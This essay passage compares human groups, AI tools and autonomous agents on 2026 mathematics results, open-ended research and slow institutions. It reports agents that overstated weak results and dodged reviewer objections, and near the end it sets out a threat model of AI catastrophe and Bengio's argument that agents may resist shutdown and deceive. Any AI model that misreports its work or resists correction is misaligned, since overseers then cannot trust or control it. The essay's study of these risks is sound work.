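Perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months to refute and write up, and the final proof has more than 4,000 lines of code from several contributors. People had to invent ways to build a suitable table, for example by starting with a small one that obeys both laws and enlarging it until only the first still holds. Theorem provers also helped by showing which simplifying assumptions were safe. In a variant of the project limited to finite tables, nobody could settle two closely related implications.

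So the machines settled nearly all the questions, but the project could not have finished if people had not settled the rest. People also chose the problem, invented most of the methods, and decided what to try when a method stopped working.

### How strangers could trust one another's proofs

More than fifty people contributed to the Equational Theories Project, many of whom had never met and didn't share a mathematical vocabulary. In a Polymath project, moderators read the contributions and combined them, but that would have been impractical with this project's millions of statements. Contributors instead had to write their results in Lean, a language whose proof checker confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results.

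An organizer posted a task, and a contributor claimed it with a comment. Software prevented two people from claiming the same task. When the contributor submitted a proof, a server automatically ran Lean and further checks on it, and maintainers reviewed the code before adding it to the shared collection. This process handled the problem of communication links well, because each person only had to satisfy one checker and a few maintainers.

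Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people had to review the definitions. Maintainers also had to welcome newcomers, repair the software and help contributors who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues regret not having a maintainer structure from the start. Contributors once developed a whole theory before anyone noticed that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already had the central concept.

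The project shows what fifty volunteers can do with narrow tools in about seven months, but under unusually good conditions. The organizers chose the problem because it suited crowds and computers. It split into millions of separate questions, and a program could check each answer. An outbreak plan can't be split up or checked this way.

### What the machines have solved

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August this had changed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents another internal model's new results on ten problems. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each. The tokens needed to find all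 ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't report what it had spent on problems the model failed to solve.

The October release was more informative about failures. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So the model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of the problems, some of it partial. Most of the results came from a single prompt. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

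OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reported in November that about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. People have to check the rest by reading the arguments. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion."

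One of the longest-standing problems to be solved was how quickly two very large n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, can be multiplied. The number of steps grows roughly as n to some power, and mathematicians had spent decades lowering the best known exponent. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In August METR saw no sign that AI was speeding up progress. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about fifty times as large as those six combined. A second paper in November proved that no method can do better. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved the first result and that the exponent has a Lean proof.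 The exponent describes growth for enormous matrices, so the result may not speed up ordinary calculations.

The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved another old problem. They showed how to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, using a method that doesn't rely on chance and runs in time proportional to the network's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that, by their account, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the argument. They were a small group using a general AI system, but their work was closer to editing than to discovery.

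### One mathematician, one model and the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year is harder to classify. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine article, according to which the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work.

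*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how mathematicians established in a day that a proof of the hypothesis was correct, though it was too long to referee in the ordinary way. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

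On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after Vakil posted it, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Alpöge and Claude are a clear case of a person and a general model achieving something great together. But their achievement is weak evidence for synergy, since nobody knows what Claude would have found alone or with a less expert partner. The discovery of the proof isn't evidence about groups either, although a collective did build Mathlib and the checkers and develop the number theory that the argument uses.

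| Result | People | Time and cost | Who chose the approach | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey-virus enzyme (Foldit) | One team of players | Three weeks, unpaid | Players | X-ray data |
| First Polymath project | 27 | 37 days, unpaid | Participants | Reading the proof |
| Fifth Busy Beaver number | 19 named authors | About two years | Participants | Coq |
| 22 million algebraic implications | Over 50 | About seven months | Participants | Lean, plus programs to extend the results |
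| Riemann hypothesis | One, with Claude | Months, cost not reported | Mostly Alpöge | Lean and other checkers |
| OpenAI's October results | Few, mostly one prompt each | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro use each | The model | Lean for about 45 percent, otherwise reading |
| Matrix multiplication | Not reported | Not reported | The model | Lean for the exponent, and a second proof by outsiders |
| Minimum spanning trees | Three | Not reported | Mostly the model | Reading the proof |

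The costs aren't fully comparable. Volunteers' time is free only to the organizer, and the figures for AI leave out the cost of training the model and usually the cost of failed attempts. A single problem can also cost far more than the October average. OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes solution it released in September, according to the newsletter that published Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

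Even so, groups with narrow tools are now well behind in mathematics. Their best results took dozens of people months or years, whereas a model now produces new results by the hundred with hardly any human guidance. A group does produce work that people understand, because its members had to explain their ideas to one another. Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof in that way. Such understanding matters more if people want to use the ideas elsewhere than if they only want to know whether a statement is true.

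### Why cheap checking favors machines

A system that is usually wrong can still be very useful if someone can cheaply pick out the right answers. Suppose a machine's attempt costs $20 and succeeds one time in ten, while a group's costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time. If a program can check each answer for $1, the machine needs ten attempts on average and costs $210 per success, compared with about $20,000 for the group.

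If experts have to check each answer, at $5,000 a time, the machine costs $50,200 per success and the group costs $30,000. The machine costs more because the experts have to examine nine failures for every success. Making it ten times cheaper to run would lower its figure only to $50,020. These invented numbers illustrate how the cost of checking can change which competitor is cheaper, even if neither becomes better or worse at research.

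Experts also make mistakes. If they accept every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones, 47 percent of the answers they accept from the machine will be wrong, compared with 9 percent from the group. That difference would matter a great deal in choosing vaccines for trials.

Easy checking helps developers as well as users, because developers can have a model attempt millions of problems and train it on which attempts passed. METR mentions this kind of training as one possible reason why language models began to contribute many discoveries, after contributing few as late as spring 2025.

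Software security is like mathematics in this respect, since you can often test a reported flaw in a program by trying to exploit it. METR found that disclosed flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and those in OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from 6 to 39 by early August. These counts somewhat overstate the change, since the cURL flaws credited to AI were mostly of low severity. In the first half of 2026, reported flaws rose by 45 percent, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10 percent.

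Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, though. METR also collected records of progress on tasks that are easy to score because success is a single number, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish or the time needed to train a small image classifier. By August 2026, none of these records showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish had been improving by about 50 points a year since 2013, with no gain in strength credited to AI. METR suggests several possible reasons, including that people have spent less on AI for these tasks and that companies keep such discoveries to themselves. Until October, the list of records without a clear acceleration also included the exponent for matrix multiplication, so the others may soon accelerate too.

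A check can also pass without testing the right thing. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the proof Lean verified for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof that people were reading.

### Research that has no quick check

Most science takes longer to judge than a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two good papers on AI that weren't yet public, gave each to an autonomous agent, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review what the agent wrote. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web.

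The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then tested them on small data sets they had invented or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with more than half of their AI model budget unspent.

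The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A proof checker shows exactly which step failed, but when a reviewer calls an experiment unconvincing, the system still has to devise a better one.

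This is one of the few direct comparisons between groups and agents on the same open question, and the groups won. But it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. The questions also favored people, because the researchers chose them from papers that people had completed after months of work. A fair test would include questions on which human teams had failed. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but newer models have since surpassed both.

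Epoch AI, a research group, reported a similar result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already had information about the method.

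In this case a numerical target made success recognizable, but testing each idea requires a training run, which costs far more than checking a proof. The company Prime Intellect let agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and likewise saw no fundamentally new method. The best models did much better than the rest by combining ideas similar to existing ones. Combining ideas this way may be enough for a lot of useful research.

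If this pattern holds, autonomous agents will have a smaller advantage on problems such as vaccine development. An agent could propose a thousand candidates in an afternoon, but trials in people take months or years, and there is money to test only a few. A bad choice is therefore expensive, and Kirgis's agents lacked, among other things, judgment about what to test. A group with AI tools could get most of an agent's speed by having AI propose the candidates and people choose among them.

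There are two reasons for caution about this. The people's advantage is partly an assumption, because slow checking makes it hard to find out whether they choose well. Checking can also become easier, as it did for OpenAI's proofs between February and August. Better simulations or automated laboratories might make it easier in parts of biology too, though they can't shorten a two-year follow-up of patients.

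### When the group can't keep up with its tools

People with AI tools don't automatically do well at open-ended research either. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) put twelve AI researchers into three teams and gave each team 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using chatbots and coding assistants. Observers recorded 33 uses of AI. They saw the teams accept one output and modify five, and recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may still have evaluated those outputs, either privately or while the observers were too busy to record it.

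All three teams complained that they couldn't absorb everything the AI produced, and two admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting." Each person had worked with an assistant in a private conversation, so teammates didn't know what it had been told or why it had reached its conclusion. One assistant's summary was full of acronyms that its user's teammates couldn't understand. One team turned the AI off while designing its experiment. When asked what they would change, the teams said they wanted to work through the stages together, one after another, and none wanted a stronger model.

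An autonomous system given the same question completed a draft in the remaining time. Nobody scored its draft or the teams' papers, so the draft may have been worthless. The study also had no teams without AI, and almost any team would struggle to write a paper in 100 minutes. Still, the study's result fits that of Brodeur's trial, where expert teams checking published research got no measurable benefit from an AI assistant.

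In the Equational Theories Project, programs also produced far more than anyone could read, but nobody had to read it because Lean checked the proofs and everything that passed went into one shared collection. The sprint teams had stronger AI but no such checker and no common workspace. A group working on a civilizational problem would usually be in the same position as the sprint teams, so it might gain more from a good way to share and test results than from a better model.

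### Is a system that returns a checked proof an agent?

The mathematical record may count for or against the proposal, depending partly on whether the new systems are classed as tools or autonomous agents. Someone types in a conjecture, and hours later the system returns a proof that an independent program can check.

Like a forecasting bot, such a system seems to be a tool by Karnofsky's test, since a person decides what to do with its answer. The user doesn't have to trust it, because a wrong proof won't pass the check. It chooses its own steps, but so do other programs that people don't generally worry are agents. The theorem provers in the Equational Theories Project chose theirs, and a route planner may compare thousands of routes without asking anyone about each.

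On the other hand, the system pursues a goal through many steps without anyone approving them, as an autonomous agent does. An ordinary theorem prover can take only a few fixed kinds of logical steps, while a language model that can write and run programs can do whatever its computer allows. Even the model's output may need careful handling. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an inert copy of the Riemann proof so that any malicious code in the original could not affect their checks.

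Aguirre's test supports the same conclusion, because it covers intelligence and generality as well as autonomy. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved an 80-year-old problem about distances between points. It stressed that the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The same model could presumably be used for many other things. Limiting it to theorems is a decision about how to use it, which OpenAI could change at any time.

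A sealed system that can only return a proof is about as safe to use as a tool can be, but somebody must first build the highly capable general model that Aguirre wants to prevent. Supporters who accept such systems as tools can say that groups match the machines in mathematics by using these systems, though the people may do little except ask the questions. If supporters reject them, they have to accept that the tools they would allow have fallen far behind, at least in mathematics.

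A prover trained only on mathematics would avoid this choice, much as AlphaFold did for proteins. The results of 2026 are little evidence of how good such a prover could be, because the best-known of them came from general models.

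## Histories of large public problems: which part was slow

A mathematical problem is finished once a proof has been found and checked, but an epidemic continues after someone has designed a vaccine, because people still have to test it, make it, pay for it and agree to take it. The benefit to society of faster discovery therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from discovery. The histories of the ozone layer, smallpox, Covid-19 and climate change give some idea of how long each of the four parts of such problems took: foreseeing, discovering, agreeing and carrying out.

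### Two successes

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. These gases were then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but there was still no global limit in 1985, when British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning.

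At first the protocol only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned nearly all use, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in developing ones, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and no tool or agent would have made them break down sooner. A 2022 United Nations assessment therefore projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

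For smallpox, the main discovery came first. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, and by 1801 he was predicting that it would wipe out the disease. The World Health Organization didn't adopt that goal until 1959, and didn't fund it seriously until 1967, after a budget vote that passed with two votes to spare. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

Part of the 163-year wait was technical. Early smallpox vaccine spoiled in the heat, and a heat-stable, freeze-dried version became practical only in the 1950s. A cheap forked needle, introduced in the 1960s, then let each batch vaccinate about four times as many people. People already doing the work came up with one of the most valuable ideas. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege's team vaccinated the people around each known case instead of everyone, and the outbreak stopped. This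 method depends on learning of new cases early, so in India more than 100,000 workers searched for them house to house.

### Covid-19 and climate change

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and US government scientists had settled on the genetic sequence for a vaccine, helped by years of work on related viruses and on mRNA, the molecule such vaccines use to carry instructions to cells. Testing took much longer. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial of their own vaccine, with more than 43,000 people, began on July 27 and reported its final result on November 18. Of the 170 participants who had caught Covid-19, 162 had received a placebo and eight the vaccine. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, nearly 11 months after the genome was published.

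Making and delivering the vaccine took longer still. At the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. In the United States, supply exceeded demand by about May 2021, so people's willingness to be vaccinated soon became the limit there.

Forecasters of Covid-19 deaths had mixed success. In April 2020 a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, started the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which combined weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the combined forecast of deaths was the most consistently accurate. Only two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat a simple baseline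 that assumed the latest figure would continue. Errors in forecasts 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in forecasts one week ahead.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were worst when officials most needed them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined the ranges that were supposed to contain the true number of cases 95 percent of the time. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the ranges contained it less than half the time. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the forecasts, is a good example of a group working with narrow tools. Its combined forecast did better than those of its members, but most of them missed the turning points in case numbers, and combining the forecasts couldn't correct an error they shared.

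Scientists foresaw climate change long before anyone agreed on what to do about it. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, a range that has held up well. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but fossil fuel emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 60 percent above their 1990 level.

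Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar panels became cheap only in the 2010s, when prices fell by about 90 percent. Much of that drop came from manufacturers learning as they built more, after governments such as Germany's had subsidized buyers. Waiting for permission can also delay a project. SunZia's developers needed about 17 years to get permission for a power line meant to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona.

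| Problem | Foreseeing | Discovering a remedy | Agreeing | Carrying out | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 11 years from warning to observed hole | About five years for main substitutes, from 1986 | 13 years (1974–1987) | 21 years to end most CFC use (1989–2010) | Carrying out |
| Smallpox | Five years after the vaccine | Vaccine in 1796, heat-stable version in the 1950s | 163 years (1796–1959) | 18 years (1959–1977) | Agreeing, partly for lack of a heat-stable vaccine |
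| Covid-19 vaccines | Reliable only a few weeks ahead | Two days to design, nearly 11 months to authorize | Disputes continued throughout | More than two years from December 2020 | Carrying out |
| Climate change | 83 years (1896–1979) | About 60 years to cheap solar power | 36 years (1979–2015) | Unfinished | Foreseeing so far, though few people were hurrying |

In three of the four cases, the longest part was agreeing on what to do or carrying it out, and in climate change those parts have caused most of the delay since 1979. But the dates are partly a matter of choice, and it is easy in hindsight to mistake Jenner's vaccine for a finished solution that the world neglected. The choice of cases matters even more, because people can write about how the world used a discovery only if someone made it. Scientists identified HIV in 1983. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine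 ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later there was still no licensed vaccine. A list that also included HIV and Alzheimer's disease would make discovery look much slower.

No autonomous agent has managed a problem of this kind. The histories show how long people took, and an agent might have carried out some tasks faster, such as tracking vaccine stocks in thousands of clinics.

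### What limits the returns to intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new AI methods, building products on them, deciding to use those products, and carrying out the wider changes that make them useful. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models, then an AI code editor, then individuals making their own simple apps.

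Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. They explain that earlier technology has already captured much of the available gain, so the parts that are still slow are usually held back by regulation or other outside constraints. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. A more intelligent system can't remove such obstacles by improving its own design.

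People can also have a product without using it well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but almost a year after its "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the main statement of the opposing view, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project may similarly gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. He lists five things that can limit the gains from intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems that are inherently unpredictable, constraints from people (including laws and habits), and the laws of physics.

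Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, but Amodei argues that intelligence can gradually find ways around many of them, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one on cells or by improving how clinical trials work. In biology, a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress. The same small group of researchers often makes them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune systems, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei reasons that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, it could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but doubts that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because some experiments have to follow others and intelligence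 doesn't make cells grow faster.

Amodei is arguing for agents in particular. He says it is a misconception to see AI as a way of analyzing data, and imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs the people or robots who run them. But the CRISPR example doesn't require that much autonomy, since a group of biologists with a good AI assistant might also have noticed the connection sooner.

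*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that electricity and the internet are poor guides to AI adoption, because advanced systems might adapt themselves to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own adoption. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, likewise disputes claims of slow adoption and strict speed limits. This may be right, but people can refuse even a system that fits their organization well, and the 2026 review lists labor opposition and political backlash among the possible causes of delay.

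### Would better drugs make trials fast?

The two sides disagree most concretely about clinical trials. Amodei thinks that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need enormous studies to detect the benefit. The Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in what Amodei counts as nine months, and Amodei thinks even that should have been about two. (The main Pfizer trial alone lasted nearly four months, so a two-month approval would have needed other evidence, such as deliberately infecting volunteers.)

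In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to speed up trials, objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo's test case is osteoporosis, a bone disease. Rat experiments predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, and 83.7 percent of their final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

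Teslo's example shows that being fairly sure a drug will work is not enough to make its trial quick, but it doesn't refute Amodei's point about drugs that work much better. Suppose 3 percent of untreated people have a fracture within three years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that prevents 40 percent of fractures, a trial needs about 2,500 people in each group. If the drug prevented all fractures, the trial would need fewer than 300 in each group, or it could keep the larger groups and give an answer in about four months. The Covid-19 trial was quick because the effect was large and so many people were catching the disease. But a short trial can't reveal a side effect that takes three years to appear, and it can't show that a drug against aging makes people live longer.

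In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) has since emphasized institutions more. Drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it with new candidates. He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients.

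The forecast has hardly changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models but still expected that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In November, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, in a clip quoted in *Disease relics* by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reports that the clip comes from a video for investors in Anthropic's stock-market listing, and points out that the 2024 timeline started only once powerful AI existed. Amodei was also more careful about particular diseases in the 2024 essay, where he expected a good chance of preventing Alzheimer's but thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse.

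Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) repeated that the thesis holds unless something like that causes a sharp break. They also expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools. The 2026 tournaments ended in rough ties, so that prediction still holds, but only narrowly.

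They have also moved toward asking how to remove the bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization for this purpose. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who point to clinical trials and stop there. They ask what prevents more drug testing on computers and how regulators could change. That is close to what Amodei now asks of governments, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how quickly institutions will respond.

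### If discovery is not the slow part

Suppose researchers need four years to find a drug and eight to get it through trials and approval. An agent that found the drug in a day would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Reforms that halved the time for trials and approval would also cut it to eight, and both together would cut it to four. Faster discovery saves four years with or without the reforms, but the reforms raise that saving from a third of the total to half.

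This calculation somewhat understates the agent's advantage, because the agent might find a hundred drugs in the time a group needs to find one. More drugs would then reach patients each year even if each took eight years, as long as there were enough patients, doctors and money to test them.

Slow institutions are therefore a reason to expect less from autonomous agents than their record in mathematics suggests, and to expect less from groups with better tools as well. The ministry's forty epidemiologists could write an excellent plan and then wait a year for the money. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted in trials as a substitute for fractures. The data was scattered among the companies that had run the trials, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit competitors too, and the regulatory path was long and unclear. Once the companies had agreed to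 share the data, software could have merged it in an afternoon.

Some of the largest gains don't require AI. In Australia, most early drug trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator, whereas American researchers must also apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to informal interviews Teslo cites, Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones.

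### When a discovery makes agreement easier

The parts are not independent, because a good enough discovery can change what people will agree to. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had questioned the science and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A treaty was then much less of a threat to the company. In 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

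Substitutes for CFCs were mostly still in development when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The prospect of substitutes made a modest agreement possible, and that agreement gave companies a reason to finish developing them. Once they were available, a stricter agreement was cheap to carry out. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to negotiate again in 2016 to limit them. Cheap solar power has made climate policy easier in a similar way, because a country that wants the cheapest electricity may now cut emissions even if it doesn't care about the climate.

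This is the best historical argument for faster discovery, by agents or anyone else. It applies when people disagree mainly because the remedy costs them money. The Covid-19 vaccines were free to patients in most countries and extremely effective, but many people still refused them because they didn't trust them. Structured deliberation might help with that distrust where a better vaccine might not.

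### Has AI shortened a slow part yet?

The 2026 evidence on clinical trials mostly describes plans. Erin Delaney of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a proposed FDA pilot in which AI tools would support decisions in early trials, such as those on doses and safety. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that the agency has begun issuing guidance on AI in drug development, and supports the effort as long as AI is used to produce better evidence and not to avoid producing it. Neither source measures time saved. Teslo thinks AI can already help with writing applications, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials, but doubts that this will shorten trials much without deeper reform.

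One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs shows how unevenly AI can speed up drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a molecule against it, which took about 18 months. The work began in 2019, but the company did not publish results from a 12-week trial with 71 patients until 2025. The results were promising, but a larger trial still had to follow.

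In public administration, the clearest time savings are also in paperwork. In 2025 the British government reported that Extract, an AI tool, could turn an old planning record into usable data in three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. Planners lose a lot of time to such records, so the tool is useful. But a council may still spend months consulting neighbors and deciding whether to allow a building.

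## Which dangers the proposal would remove and which it would leave

If slow institutions limit what autonomous agents can add, the case for doing without agents depends heavily on how much danger that would avoid. Supporters of tools worry most that an AI system might cause a catastrophe that nobody asked it to cause.

For that to happen, four conditions must all hold at once. The system must have a harmful aim, meaning that its behavior steadily works toward an outcome people wouldn't want. It must be able to plan over long periods, because something like disabling a country's power grid takes many steps. It must have access to things it can act on, such as bank accounts, laboratory machines or people who follow its instructions. Finally, people must fail to stop it in time.

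| | Harmful aim | Long-range planning | Access to act | Chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Very unlikely | Only within its one task | Only through its user | The user can ignore the output |
| AI assistant | Possible | Often | Only through its user | Depends on how well the user checks |
| Autonomous agent | Possible | Yes | Yes | Depends on monitoring, and on how fast it acts |

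The safety argument for tools is that several conditions must all hold for the danger to arise, so removing one is enough. A program that plans truck routes meets almost none of them. An assistant may lack only access, and it gains that if its user follows its recommendations without thinking.

The four conditions aren't independent, because a system with a harmful aim and the ability to plan would probably look for access and try not to be stopped. If each condition had a one in ten chance of holding, regardless of the others, all four would hold once in 10,000 cases. If a system that met the first two succeeded half the time at each of the others, all four would hold once in 400 cases. Keeping a system from having a harmful aim or planning far ahead is therefore safer than relying only on denying it access. This favors Aguirre's version of the proposal, which limits what AI systems are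 capable of, over Karnofsky's, which only requires that a person take the last step.

### Intelligence without agency

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain how an agent could acquire a harmful goal without anyone intending it. People may describe a goal badly, or training may produce a system that behaves well in tests but has learned a different goal. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. For example, an agent told to end an outbreak has a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody asked it to, because it can't end the outbreak once it is off.

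The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. If asked whether a new vaccine protects infants, it would set out the competing explanations of the trial results and estimate how likely each is. It could also work out which experiment would best distinguish between them, but people would have to run it.

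Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. If it forecasts a vaccine shortage, clinics may hoard doses and cause one. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world, so that it would gain nothing by making its own forecasts come true. They would also train it on a problem with a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to the right probabilities. By contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. But their system is guaranteed to reach the right probabilities only in the limit of unlimited computing power, so any real system would fall short. Their paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system.

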